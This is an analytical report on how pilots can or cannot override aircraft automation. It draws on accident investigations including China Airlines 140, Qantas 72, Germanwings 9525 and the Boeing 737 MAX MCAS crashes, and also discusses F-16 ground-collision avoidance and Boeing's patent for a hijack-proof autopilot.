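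FAA guidance for testing autopilot failures includes assumed times for a pilot to recognise a failure and start recovering. When a failure drives a control hard over, the assumed recognition time should normally be at least one second. The test pilot then waits three seconds before starting to recover in climb, cruise, descent or holding, and one second in manoeuvring flight or on the approach. There is no delay in the last part of a landing, for example below 80 feet.

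The delays start when the pilot recognizes the fault, which can be long after it occurs. Movement of the control wheel does not count as recognition, because the pilot may not be watching the wheel. In cruise, the FAA acknowledges that a slow roll may go unnoticed "for a significant period of time" unless the aircraft has an alert for excessive bank. An earlier FAA circular justified the one-second and three-second delays partly by noting that procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. The delays are therefore test assumptions about an attentive crew, and are of little use for predicting how quickly a distracted crew would respond.

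The table applies the same calculation to three situations, using invented numbers. In cruise, a fault slowly rolls the aircraft towards a dangerous dive. On the approach, a fault lowers the nose at 200 feet, and the aircraft sinks at an average of 25 feet per second, which leaves eight seconds before it reaches the ground. In the third case, the system will shut down an engine after ten seconds unless the pilot vetoes it.

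| Illustrative times, in seconds | Cruise at 35,000 feet | Approach at 200 feet | Ten-second veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Decision | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Action | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recovery | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Time available | 60 | 8 | 10 |
| Margin | 32 | 1 | 2 |

The override succeeds in all three cases. If a radio call delays detection by five seconds, the pilot still has 27 seconds to spare in cruise, but is four seconds too late on the approach and three seconds too late to veto the shutdown. The approach figure is slightly too high, because the descent starts to slow once the recovery begins. Halving the time needed to press a button would save only a quarter of a second on the approach, while detecting the fault sooner could save much more.

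### China Airlines Flight 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600R was approaching Nagoya, Japan, in good visibility. The first officer was flying by hand and the captain was monitoring. The following sequence comes from the official Japanese inquiry, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). Heights in the report are pressure altitudes, and 500 feet corresponds to about 360 feet above the ground.

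| Seconds | Height | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,070 ft | The first officer accidentally triggers the go lever, which commands a go-around; thrust rises |
| 13 | 1,040 ft | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which start in go-around mode |
| About 31 | 880 ft | The stabiliser reaches its nose-up limit while the first officer pushes the nose down |
| 44 | 700 ft | The first officer disconnects both autopilots |
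| 52 | 570 ft | An automatic protection adds thrust because the angle of attack is too high |
| 58 | About 500 ft | The captain takes over and pushes the wheel fully forward |
| 66 | 600 ft, climbing | The captain abandons the landing and increases thrust; the climb steepens |
| 80 | Climbing | The stall warning sounds |
| 86 | 1,730 ft | The aircraft stops climbing and begins to fall |
| 100 | Ground | The aircraft crashes beside the runway |

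The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board. It began when the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever. The cockpit layout made this easy because the lever was below the knob of the thrust lever, and pilots operated it by moving their fingers in the same direction as when gripping the knob. The investigators thought that the first officer might have mistaken the go lever for the autothrottle disconnect button, or caught it while adjusting the thrust.

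The captain noticed within seconds that the aircraft was in go-around mode and told the first officer to disengage it. Instead, one of them engaged the autopilots, probably to get back to the glide slope, but the investigators could not establish which pilot did so. To leave go-around mode, the crew had to select both a new lateral mode and a new vertical mode, and selecting the landing mode directly did not cancel it. The captain pointed out twice more that the mode was still on, and kept telling the first officer to push.

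The first officer's push outweighed the autopilot's elevator command for a while, and the aircraft descended towards the correct path. This was an override by the definition at the start of this section, but only of the elevators. The autopilot was still moving the stabiliser in the opposite direction, from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up in about 18 seconds. The stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so each degree of stabiliser movement has a much larger effect.

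On this aircraft, the same push would have disconnected the autopilot above 1,500 feet, where the NTSB said it took about 33 pounds of force on the control column. Below that height, in the landing and go-around modes, no amount of force would disconnect it. The trim switches on the control wheels did not work in these modes either. The cockpit recorder picked up the sound of a trim switch three times while the autopilots were on, so the first officer may have been trying to trim the nose down with a switch that had no effect.

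The crew also had little to warn them that the aircraft was out of trim. The aircraft made a distinctive sound when a pilot used the trim switches in manual flight, but not when the autopilot moved the stabiliser, and it had no out-of-trim light. The manual warned against overriding the autopilot in go-around mode, but the investigators found its descriptions hard to understand. They suggested that the captain's experience on the Boeing 747 might have led him to expect that he could safely overpower the autopilot. The A300 also let pilots assist the autopilot by hand while it was capturing the approach beams, which could have encouraged the same belief.

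After 31 seconds of autopilot operation, the first officer used the right control and both autopilots disconnected, but the stabiliser stayed at 12.3 degrees. Two seconds later the first officer told the captain, "I still cannot push it down." The crew now also needed to trim the nose down and keep the thrust low until the trim had taken effect. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so extra thrust pushes the nose up. The automatic protection added thrust eight seconds after the disconnection. The captain reduced it on taking over but soon increased it again to go around, and the nose eventually rose to more than 52 degrees.

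The Nagoya accident shows how little the FAA's one-second reaction time covers, because that figure assumes that a pilot has already recognised a malfunction. The autopilot at Nagoya had not malfunctioned and was flying the mode that the crew had left selected. The captain recognised the mode quickly but apparently never recognised the position of the stabiliser, so most of the delay was in detecting the problem. It is unclear from the official account exactly when the aircraft became unrecoverable, though the crew's options narrowed sharply once the thrust rose.

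The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed 12 contributing factors, including the captain's late takeover, poor coordination between the pilots, and the design. It is difficult to treat the crew's mistakes as the whole explanation, because a different crew had already had the same problem on a closely related aircraft. In February 1991, an Interflug A310 approaching Moscow pitched up severely three times after its crew, apparently without realising it, had pushed against the autopilot. The first climb took the aircraft above 1,500 feet, where the force disconnected the autopilot, but the stabiliser was still out of position and the aircraft pitched up twice more before the crew regained control.

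### What changed after Nagoya

In June 1993, ten months before the crash, Airbus issued a service bulletin for a modification to the A300-600's flight control computers. With the new software, a force of about 33 pounds would also disconnect the autopilot in the landing and go-around modes if the aircraft was more than 400 feet above the ground. Airbus classed the change as recommended, not mandatory, and China Airlines had not made it on this aircraft.

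Letting a firm push on the controls disconnect the autopilots would probably have prevented the accident. The first officer was pushing at well above 400 feet when the autopilots engaged, so a firm push should have disconnected them before the stabiliser had moved far. The NTSB concluded that either this or an alert that the stabiliser was moving would probably have been enough.

The change became compulsory in stages. A week after the crash, Taiwan's aviation authority ordered China Airlines to make it promptly, and the airline finished in September 1994. France, where Airbus is based, issued an order in August that gave operators 24 months. The FAA allowed 60 days from November. Airbus reclassified the bulletin as mandatory in December.

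The NTSB objected to the 400-foot limit. Airbus reasoned that a pilot that close to the ground would need only small inputs, and that the forces should not become very high before landing. The NTSB replied that the stabiliser would still have time to reach its limit, and that the aircraft could then stall or land nose-down. It wanted a push to disconnect the autopilot at any height and in any mode. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission also asked for an override that worked at every height and in every phase of flight, and recommended functions to prevent the opposing trim and warn pilots of it directly. The NTSB had the better argument, because a pilot near the ground has less time to notice a silent trim movement.

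The problem was wider than one Airbus model. In a Federal Register notice (1999), the FAA listed among its concerns dangerous out-of-trim conditions caused by pilots and autopilots acting against each other, and it assigned a working group to review section 25.1329. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) introduced the rule's current text. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) reported that the amendments added provisions on override, speed protection and what the cockpit must display, and brought US requirements closer to European ones.

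The new standards applied to new designs and significant changes to existing ones, so aircraft types that regulators had already approved did not automatically have to meet them. Even among newer types, the FAA accepts both autopilots that disconnect when the pilot applies force to the controls and autopilots that safely stay on. A pilot who changes aircraft may therefore find that the same push disconnects one autopilot but not another.

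## Automation that limits or overrules the pilot

The methods for taking back control depend on designers giving the pilot final authority, but some systems are designed to limit or overrule the pilot. Airbus flight computers normally prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft, F-16 fighters carry software that steers the aircraft away from the ground without waiting for the pilot's approval, and Boeing has patented an autopilot that nobody on board could switch off.

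### Legal authority and control authority

The US rule 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). AOPA's *Who's the Boss* compares this power to that of a ship's captain in the days of sail. At airlines, the pilot in command also has full control and authority over the other crew members, "without limitation" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

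Legal authority determines who may make decisions and who is responsible for the result. Control authority is the physical power to move the aircraft. A pilot can have one without the other. For example, a captain locked out of the cockpit keeps legal authority but has no control authority.

Neither rule requires the aircraft to carry out every pilot command. The FAA has certified airliners whose computers block some commands, so "final authority" does not mean unlimited use of the elevators. The captain remains responsible for the operation of the aircraft even when a computer blocks the captain's commands.

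### Hard limits and soft limits

A hard limit is one the pilot cannot exceed in normal operation, however hard they pull. At a soft limit, the controls resist, but the pilot can exceed the limit by using more force.

Airbus builds hard limits into its fly-by-wire airliners. *In-flight upset* (2011), a report by Australia's accident investigators, the ATSB, describes how these limits work on the A330. The flight control computers follow one of three sets of rules, called control laws. Under normal law, they limit angle of attack, pitch, bank, speed and load factor (the force on the structure, measured in multiples of gravity, or g). For example, a pilot who holds the stick fully to one side can bank the aircraft to 67 degrees but no further.

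Boeing chose soft limits for the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the computers push the control wheel back towards level, but the pilot can hold the bank by force. Near a stall, the control column becomes heavier, but the pilot can still pull it back. The 777 also has a switch that disconnects the primary flight computers, leaving a more direct electrical link from the controls to the control surfaces.

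Hard limits can disappear after failures. On the A330, certain faults put the computers into alternate law, which removes some protections, including the one against a high angle of attack, and changes the logic of others. Further faults lead to direct law, which has no envelope protection and moves each surface in proportion to the pilot's input. The computers remove the limits because they can no longer enforce them reliably. A pilot may therefore lose stall protection when several other things have failed, and has to notice that pulling the sidestick fully back is no longer safe.

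The A330 has no single button that removes the limits. A crew can force the computers out of normal law by switching off some of the equipment that feeds them, but the crew must know which equipment to choose.

### The argument for hard limits

The argument has four premises:

1. Designers know where the limit is.
2. The sensors correctly measure how close the aircraft is to it.
3. No emergency calls for exceeding it.
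4. A computer reacts better than a pilot near the limit.

If all four are true, a pilot gains nothing from being able to exceed the limit and could lose the aircraft by doing so.

Designers know the limits of a clean, intact aircraft well, but ice lowers the angle at which a wing stalls, and damage can weaken the structure. A computer that still uses the normal limits may then let the pilot stall the wing or overload the structure. The usual reply is that designers leave a margin and adjust the limit for flap setting and speed. A pilot may know even less about the state of the wing, so the chance that the limit is wrong is a reason not to trust it completely, but little reason to let the pilot exceed it.

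The margin also means that an aircraft can usually survive slightly more force than the computers allow, and a pilot might need that extra force in an emergency. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet towards the Pacific. It reached about 5 g during the recovery, twice the 2.5 g that Airbus computers normally allow with the flaps up. The forces damaged the aircraft, but everyone survived. Defenders of hard limits can reply that a bank limit might have prevented the dive. They can also point to a more common emergency, in which a pilot has to avoid a mountain ahead. With hard limits, the pilot can pull fully back at once without worrying about a stall, while a pilot with soft limits has to judge how hard to pull without stalling. This reply is persuasive for most emergencies, but it does not rule out that a pilot will someday need the extra force.

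The computer reacts faster than the pilot. The A330's computers check angle of attack 25 times a second, while the FAA's autopilot tests normally allow a pilot at least one second just to recognise a serious failure. But if the computer's command is wrong, that speed leaves the pilot less time to correct it. Below 500 feet, where a mistake would be most dangerous, Airbus accepted a slower response, and the high-angle-of-attack protection acts only if the reading stays too high for two seconds.

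The premise about sensors has had the clearest test, on a Qantas flight in 2008.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 with 315 people on board was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. One of its three air data units, which turn sensor signals into speeds, heights and angles, began sending brief false values. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain started flying by hand. The crew heard repeated warnings that the aircraft was stalling and flying too fast. The captain did not trust his display, so he used the first officer's and the standby instruments.

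Two minutes after the first spike, the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The pitch-down threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder one followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, and the captain diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

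Unlike MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, the A330's protection could compare three. The computers normally averaged the readings from sensor 1, on the left of the fuselage, and sensor 2, on the right. They did not use the middle value of the three because sensors 2 and 3 were close together and could both be wrong in the same way if the aircraft flew slightly sideways, which would make the middle value wrong too.

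The software handled bad readings separately. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that sensor's air data unit for the rest of the flight. Otherwise, after the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average without comparing it with the third sensor.

The computers could use false data if two short spikes occurred 1.2 seconds apart. The first spike started the waiting period but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit, and the second was present when the period ended. Sensor 1's value was then 50.6 degrees and sensor 2's was a correct 2.3 degrees, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees, compared with a normal range in flight of 1 to 10 degrees.

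In response to this false value, the high-angle-of-attack protection moved the elevators four degrees nose-down, and another function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added six degrees. According to the ATSB, the pilot's stick had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds in the first event and 2.8 seconds in the second.

Averaging made the problem worse in one respect, because the correct reading from sensor 2 kept the average below 30 degrees. Above 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to alternate law and dropped the high-angle-of-attack protection.

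The accident shows that the assumption of correct sensor data can fail even when two of three sources are right. The captain had already stopped using the faulty unit's data, but he could not make the flight control computers reject it in time. The cockpit had no angle-of-attack display, and none of the messages before the first pitch-down warned of a problem with the flight controls. A soft limit would have let the captain's pull take effect sooner, but it might not have prevented many of the injuries because the nose was dropping before he could react.

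The accident is weaker evidence that hard limits are a bad policy overall. It was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, and Airbus redesigned the software afterwards. The ATSB also considered a worse outcome very unlikely. Below 500 feet, for example, a spike could not last the required two seconds, because the computers would reject the unit after one second. A full comparison would also need to count the stalls that the same protection has prevented, which is much harder.

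Airbus had judged it extremely improbable that two sensors would give similar wrong values and the software would reject the correct one. In November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors froze in position on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 as it climbed away from Bilbao. According to German investigators, the angle-of-attack protection pushed the nose down and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. The crew eventually switched off one of the air data units, which put the aircraft into alternate law and removed the protection. Having several sensors helps much less when a single cause, such as ice, can disable two of them.

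### The F-16's ground collision system

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) also overrides the pilot, but only for a few seconds and only to avoid hitting the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* traces the system to nearly three decades of research by the company, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, with flight tests on an F-16D beginning in 2009.

The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. As long as the recovery would clear the ground by a set margin, the system does not intervene. When the predicted clearance is about to fall below that margin, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot.

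Defence Blog reports that Auto GCAS starts a recovery without any action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it. On the F-16, the pilot does this by holding down a paddle switch on the stick, which an unconscious pilot cannot do.

The developers ranked their design priorities as "do no harm", "do not impede" and "avoid collisions", in that order. Not impeding the pilot ranks above avoiding collisions because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a pilot who is repeatedly interrupted during an attack may switch the system off. A recovery that starts as late as possible interferes less. It is also more likely to be needed, because a conscious pilot who had seen the ground would normally have pulled up by then.

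Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how the system saved a foreign pilot who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. Fighter Sweep reports that, on what appears to be the same flight, the recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, and less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and the full recovery. An aircraft diving vertically at that speed would cover 8,760 feet in about eight seconds. An instructor in another aircraft could radio the student in that time but could not take over the controls.

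AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the highest official count, crediting the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The page is undated, so the current total may be higher. It also states that 75% of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. The saves are strong evidence that the system works, since each involved an aircraft that was about to crash. The 98% is a developer's estimate, and neither it nor the count of saves measures how often the system pulls up unnecessarily.

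The Air Force extended the technology to the F-35 in 2019, but it would be harder to adapt to an airliner. At the same speed, an aircraft that pulls up at 2.5 g needs a curve about 2.7 times as wide as one that pulls up at 5 g. An airliner also rolls more slowly. It would have to start its recovery much earlier, when a normal approach to an airport among mountains might still look like a collision course.

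The system protects a pilot who is unconscious, distracted or disoriented, but it cannot protect passengers from a pilot who wants to crash, because that pilot can override it.

### Germanwings Flight 9525

The principle that the pilot must always be able to overrule the automation assumes that the pilot wants to land safely. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings A320 deliberately flew it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, describes the sequence of events.

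The captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24. Twenty-nine seconds later, the autopilot's selected altitude changed from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest value available. The autopilot began the descent, and the co-pilot later increased the selected speed to the A320's maximum operating speed. The captain asked to be let in, and someone eventually struck the door violently. The ground proximity warning sounded 25 seconds before the aircraft hit the mountain at 9:41:06.

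The automation worked as designed throughout. A steady descent at a permitted speed stays within the limits on bank, pitch and angle of attack, so envelope protection did not intervene. The warning system detected the terrain but could only warn the co-pilot to pull up.

The door also worked as designed. In case the pilot inside was unconscious, someone outside could enter an emergency code, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds and then unlocked the door for five seconds if nobody inside responded. But a pilot inside could move a switch to "lock", which disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could repeat this as often as necessary. The co-pilot therefore had sole control of the aircraft, even though the captain was in command of the flight.

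A second pilot might have resisted, but earlier crashes show that this does not always work. In 1999, the captain of an EgyptAir Boeing 767 returned to the cockpit and tried to raise the nose while the relief co-pilot continued to command it down. On a Japan Airlines DC-8 in 1982, the co-pilot could not overcome a mentally ill captain who pushed the control column forward with both hands. A rule that the human must prevail over the automation does not determine which pilot should prevail when two pilots disagree.

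Letting the person outside override the cockpit door lock would create the opposite danger. The BEA also describes a US flight on which the captain became severely disturbed, left the cockpit and tried to get back in with his code. The first officer had passengers restrain him and landed at Amarillo, Texas. If any pilot could have opened the door from outside, the captain might have got back in.

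The BEA considered fingerprint access, keys for the pilots, and a toilet inside the secure area. It recommended no change to the door because it judged an attack from the cabin a greater threat than a pilot inside the cockpit, and because the alternatives weakened security or added cost for little security benefit. Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit or take equivalent precautions. The BEA accepted that this could make suicide harder but warned that it also put another person within reach of the controls. The BEA's 11 recommendations mainly concerned mental health, medical confidentiality, loss of income and support for pilots, and none called for automation that could overrule a pilot.

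The Germanwings crash is a clear counterexample to the claim that the person at the controls must always prevail. It does not show that a computer should prevail instead, because the computer would first have to distinguish a murderous descent from a legitimate one. An emergency descent after a loss of cabin pressure also begins suddenly, at high speed, and the pilots may be too busy to answer the radio. Closeness to the mountains was a much better sign of danger, but it appeared only late in the descent.

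### The autopilot that nobody on board could switch off

Boeing received a US patent in 2006 for an autopilot meant to defeat hijackers. In the patent, the system could be engaged by the pilots, by a sensor that detected force on the cockpit door, or by someone on the ground using radio. It would then disconnect the onboard controls and draw power through a route that no one on board could reach. It would fly and land the aircraft using stored commands or commands from the ground.

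The inventors reason that hijackers gain nothing by threatening a pilot who cannot comply. This works only if the lockout is complete, because a hijacker could force the crew to use any available override, including an accessible disconnect button that would otherwise be a safeguard.

No airliner is known to use the system, and the patent does not show that a working version exists. The system would break the quick-disengagement rule in 14 CFR 25.1329. The table compares it with the other designs.

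| Design | When it acts | What the pilot can do | If its information is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft limit (Boeing 777) | Near the edge of the flight envelope | Use more force | The pilot can fly through the resistance |
| Hard limit (Airbus normal law) | Near the edge of the flight envelope | Nothing directly; force a change of control law by switching equipment off | The pilot may lose control of pitch until the false value clears or the law changes |
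| Auto GCAS | Just before a predicted ground collision | Hold the override switch | A conscious pilot can stop the recovery |
| Uninterruptible autopilot | After a suspected hijacking, until landing | Nothing | Nobody on board can correct it |

The system might have saved the Germanwings passengers. The locked-out captain could have had someone on the ground engage it, or triggered a sensor by hitting the door. The recorder picked up the first violent blows about a minute and a half before the crash, so the sensor alone would have left little time. The sensor would have registered the captain as the attacker, so engaging the system would have helped only because it takes control away from everyone.

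A false activation would be much more serious than one of emergency autoland, which a pilot can cancel. A drunken passenger might set off the door sensor, or an attacker might do so deliberately to disable the crew. The radio link would also give an authorised controller, a dishonest employee or a hacker a way to take over the aircraft from the ground. Encryption could keep out some hackers, but it would not stop an insider with the right credentials.

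Locking pilots out would also make faults and emergencies harder to handle. On Qantas Flight 72, the captain could ignore a faulty display and choose where to land, but a locked-out captain could do neither. If the autopilot's wiring caught fire, the crew could not cut its power. The system would need to handle blocked runways, engine failures and bad sensor data at least as well as the pilots it had locked out. The argument for accepting lower reliability in Garmin's Autoland does not apply to a system that may lock out two healthy pilots.

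A narrower option would be a terrain avoidance system that pilots cannot override, which would block a descent into a mountain but otherwise leave them in control. It could have stopped the Germanwings descent, but the co-pilot would still have been alone at the controls and could have tried something else, such as shutting down the engines. A wrong map or faulty height reading could also cause the system to block a normal landing, and a crew with smoke in the cabin and little fuel left would have no way to override it.

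## The Boeing 737 MAX: an override that existed and failed

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could override its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. A thumb switch stopped it, and another pair of switches cut off the motor it used. Even so, two crews lost control after false sensor readings triggered MCAS. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board.

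### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a set of September 2019 recommendations to the FAA. Boeing added MCAS to counter this tendency. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS as part of the speed trim system, which already moved the stabiliser automatically in manual flight to improve handling.

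MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps fully up. It used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. If the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. A full command at low speed lasted a little over nine seconds and moved the stabiliser about 2.5 degrees. Boeing originally set a limit of 0.6 degrees, but raised the limit when it extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect.

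When the angle of attack fell, MCAS was supposed to move the stabiliser back. A pilot could interrupt it at any time with the electric trim switch on the control wheel. But if the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again. If a sensor was stuck on a high value, this cycle could repeat indefinitely.

### Why pulling back did not stop it

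On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped nose-down trim. The MAX kept this protection for other automatic trim but not for MCAS. A pilot approaching a stall is usually already pulling back, so the protection would have cancelled MCAS when Boeing wanted it to work.

Pulling back on the column still raised the elevators, but the stabiliser kept moving against the pilot's input, as it had on the A300 at Nagoya. A pilot who had learned on an older 737 that a firm pull stops the trim would have wrongly expected it to stop MCAS.

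The two trim cutout switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the pilots' electric trim, leaving only the hand wheel. On the previous 737, one switch cut the automatic trim and the other cut the pilots' electric trim. On the MAX, either switch cut both, so pilots could no longer turn off the automatic trim and keep their electric trim.

### What Boeing assumed and what pilots knew

Before the Lion Air crash, the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS. Boeing expected crews to treat a malfunction as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure they already had, which was to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, use the cutout switches and trim by hand.

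For its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted command, trim against it immediately and follow the procedure from memory, without exceptional skill or strength. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance. Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. This movement turned the trim wheel, made the column heavier and lowered the nose.

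The test did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause the movement. A false angle-of-attack reading also corrupts the airspeed and altitude shown on one side of the cockpit and sets off the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the column to warn of a stall. The NTSB found that Boeing had not examined how these alerts together would affect a crew, either in its simulator tests or in its safety analysis. Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two categories below "catastrophic".

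The FAA did not examine MCAS closely either. AIN (2020) reports that Boeing had presented it as a change to the speed trim system that would activate only in limited conditions. The FAA focused on features it considered riskier, such as the larger engines, and received the formal MCAS risk assessments only in the fifth year of certification.

### Lion Air: two flights with one fault

The aircraft used for Flight 610 had the same fault the evening before, when a different crew flew it to Jakarta. Mechanics had just installed a replacement angle-of-attack sensor, which a repair shop had miscalibrated. The sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and the captain's stick shaker ran for the whole flight.

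After the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds and the crew trimmed it back. This happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain cut the trim with the cutout switches, but when he returned them to normal, the problem reappeared almost immediately. He cut the trim again, and the crew flew to Jakarta trimming with the hand wheel. They also had the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

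This crew did what Boeing expected, but more slowly. Afterwards, the captain reported disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light for the system that adjusts how heavy the elevators feel. He did not report the stick shaker or the crew's use of the runaway stabiliser procedure. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the official Indonesian account, links the captain's incomplete report to the failure to fix the aircraft.

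The next morning's crew had the same false reading, stick shaker and conflicting instruments, and the first officer asked a controller what altitude the radar showed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS activated twice, and they trimmed against it each time. They then extended the flaps for nearly two minutes, which stopped MCAS, though they had no manual explaining why.

When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS started again. It activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The crew kept countering it with the electric trim but did not use the cutout switches. Near the end, the captain handed control to the first officer, and the last few trim inputs did not fully cancel the nose-down movement. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off.

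Each press of the trim switch had worked, which may partly explain why the crew did not recognise runaway stabiliser trim. Boeing expected pilots to recognise it from continuous movement, but MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed, then started again later. The turning trim wheel was also a poor clue, because the ordinary speed trim system turns it in manual flight too.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

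On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive warning that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim. The agency told pilots to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the stabiliser trim switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. They could first use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column. The directive did not name MCAS, but Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later.

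The Ethiopian crew therefore had information the Lion Air crews had lacked. The captain had 8,122 flying hours, including 103 on the MAX, and the first officer had 361 in total. The sequence below comes from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). One unit of stabiliser trim is about one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down.

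| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Just after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading begins to go wrong, soon reaching 74.5° against about 15° on the right; the captain's stick shaker starts |
| 05:39:23 | The autopilot engages on the third attempt and stays on for 32 seconds |
| 05:40:00 | With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moves the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds; a "Don't sink" warning sounds |
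| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for about two seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS starts again; the captain trims nose-up for nine seconds and returns the stabiliser to 2.3 units |
| 05:40:35 | The first officer suggests the cutout switches, and the crew probably moves them three seconds later |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, but the stabiliser does not move |
| 05:41:21 | The overspeed warning starts as the right airspeed passes 340 knots |
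| 05:41:47 | The first officer offers to trim by hand; seconds later he says it is not working |
| 05:43:11 | The cutout switches are back at normal, and the recorder registers two brief nose-up trim inputs |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS moves the stabiliser from 2.3 to 1 unit |
| 05:43:44 | The recordings end, with the aircraft more than 40° nose-down at about 500 knots |

The first officer named the right control 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. If the crew had responded within the delays the FAA usually uses in tests, they would have reacted during MCAS's first command, which lasted nine seconds. But the pilots were already facing a stall warning, conflicting speed and altitude readings, and a caution about the heater on the left angle-of-attack sensor.

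The cutout switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser 2.3 units below the 4.6 units it was at before the first MCAS command. The captain had stopped trimming soon after the ground proximity warning ended. MCAS also moved the stabiliser faster than his trim switch did, so he needed about nine seconds to undo seven seconds of MCAS. At that rate, he would have had to hold the switch for roughly another 11 seconds to return the stabiliser to 4.6 units.

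For the next two and a half minutes, the crew held the column back with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did.

### Why the hand wheel would not turn

The trim wheel drives the stabiliser through cables and a large screw. The pilots were pulling back to hold the nose up, which raised the elevators. Air pushing on the raised elevators also loaded the stabiliser, making the wheel harder to turn towards nose-up trim.

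The aircraft's increasing speed added to the load. Aerodynamic force rises with the square of airspeed, so at the same control angles it would have nearly doubled between the first MCAS activation, at 267 knots, and the end of the cutout period, at 367 knots.

A pilot can reduce the load by easing the column forward, turning the trim wheel while the nose drops, and then pulling up again. This manoeuvre loses height, and the aircraft was only about 1,500 feet above the airport's elevation when the crew cut the trim. Slowing down would also have helped, but the engines stayed near take-off thrust for most of the flight. The autothrottle had stopped receiving valid commands, without an explicit alert, and nobody reduced the thrust by hand. The crew also had conflicting warnings. The overspeed warning was a reason to reduce thrust, but the stick shaker was still warning of a stall.

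The crew apparently restored power to the trim because they could not move the wheel. No one explained the decision on the voice recorder, but the crew's two brief inputs suggest that they wanted to use the electric trim. A longer input might have raised the nose. MCAS activated for the last time ten seconds later.

### How investigators divided the responsibility

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) recounts that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. They included Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, the missing guidance on MCAS, the miscalibrated sensor, the incomplete defect report and the crew's difficulty in managing the alerts and workload. In this account, Boeing's design started the sequence of events, but the crash also required failures in maintenance and crew performance.

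The Ethiopian investigators put much more weight on the design. They attributed the crash to repeated MCAS commands after a false angle-of-attack reading and called the activation "unrecoverable" in their probable cause, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

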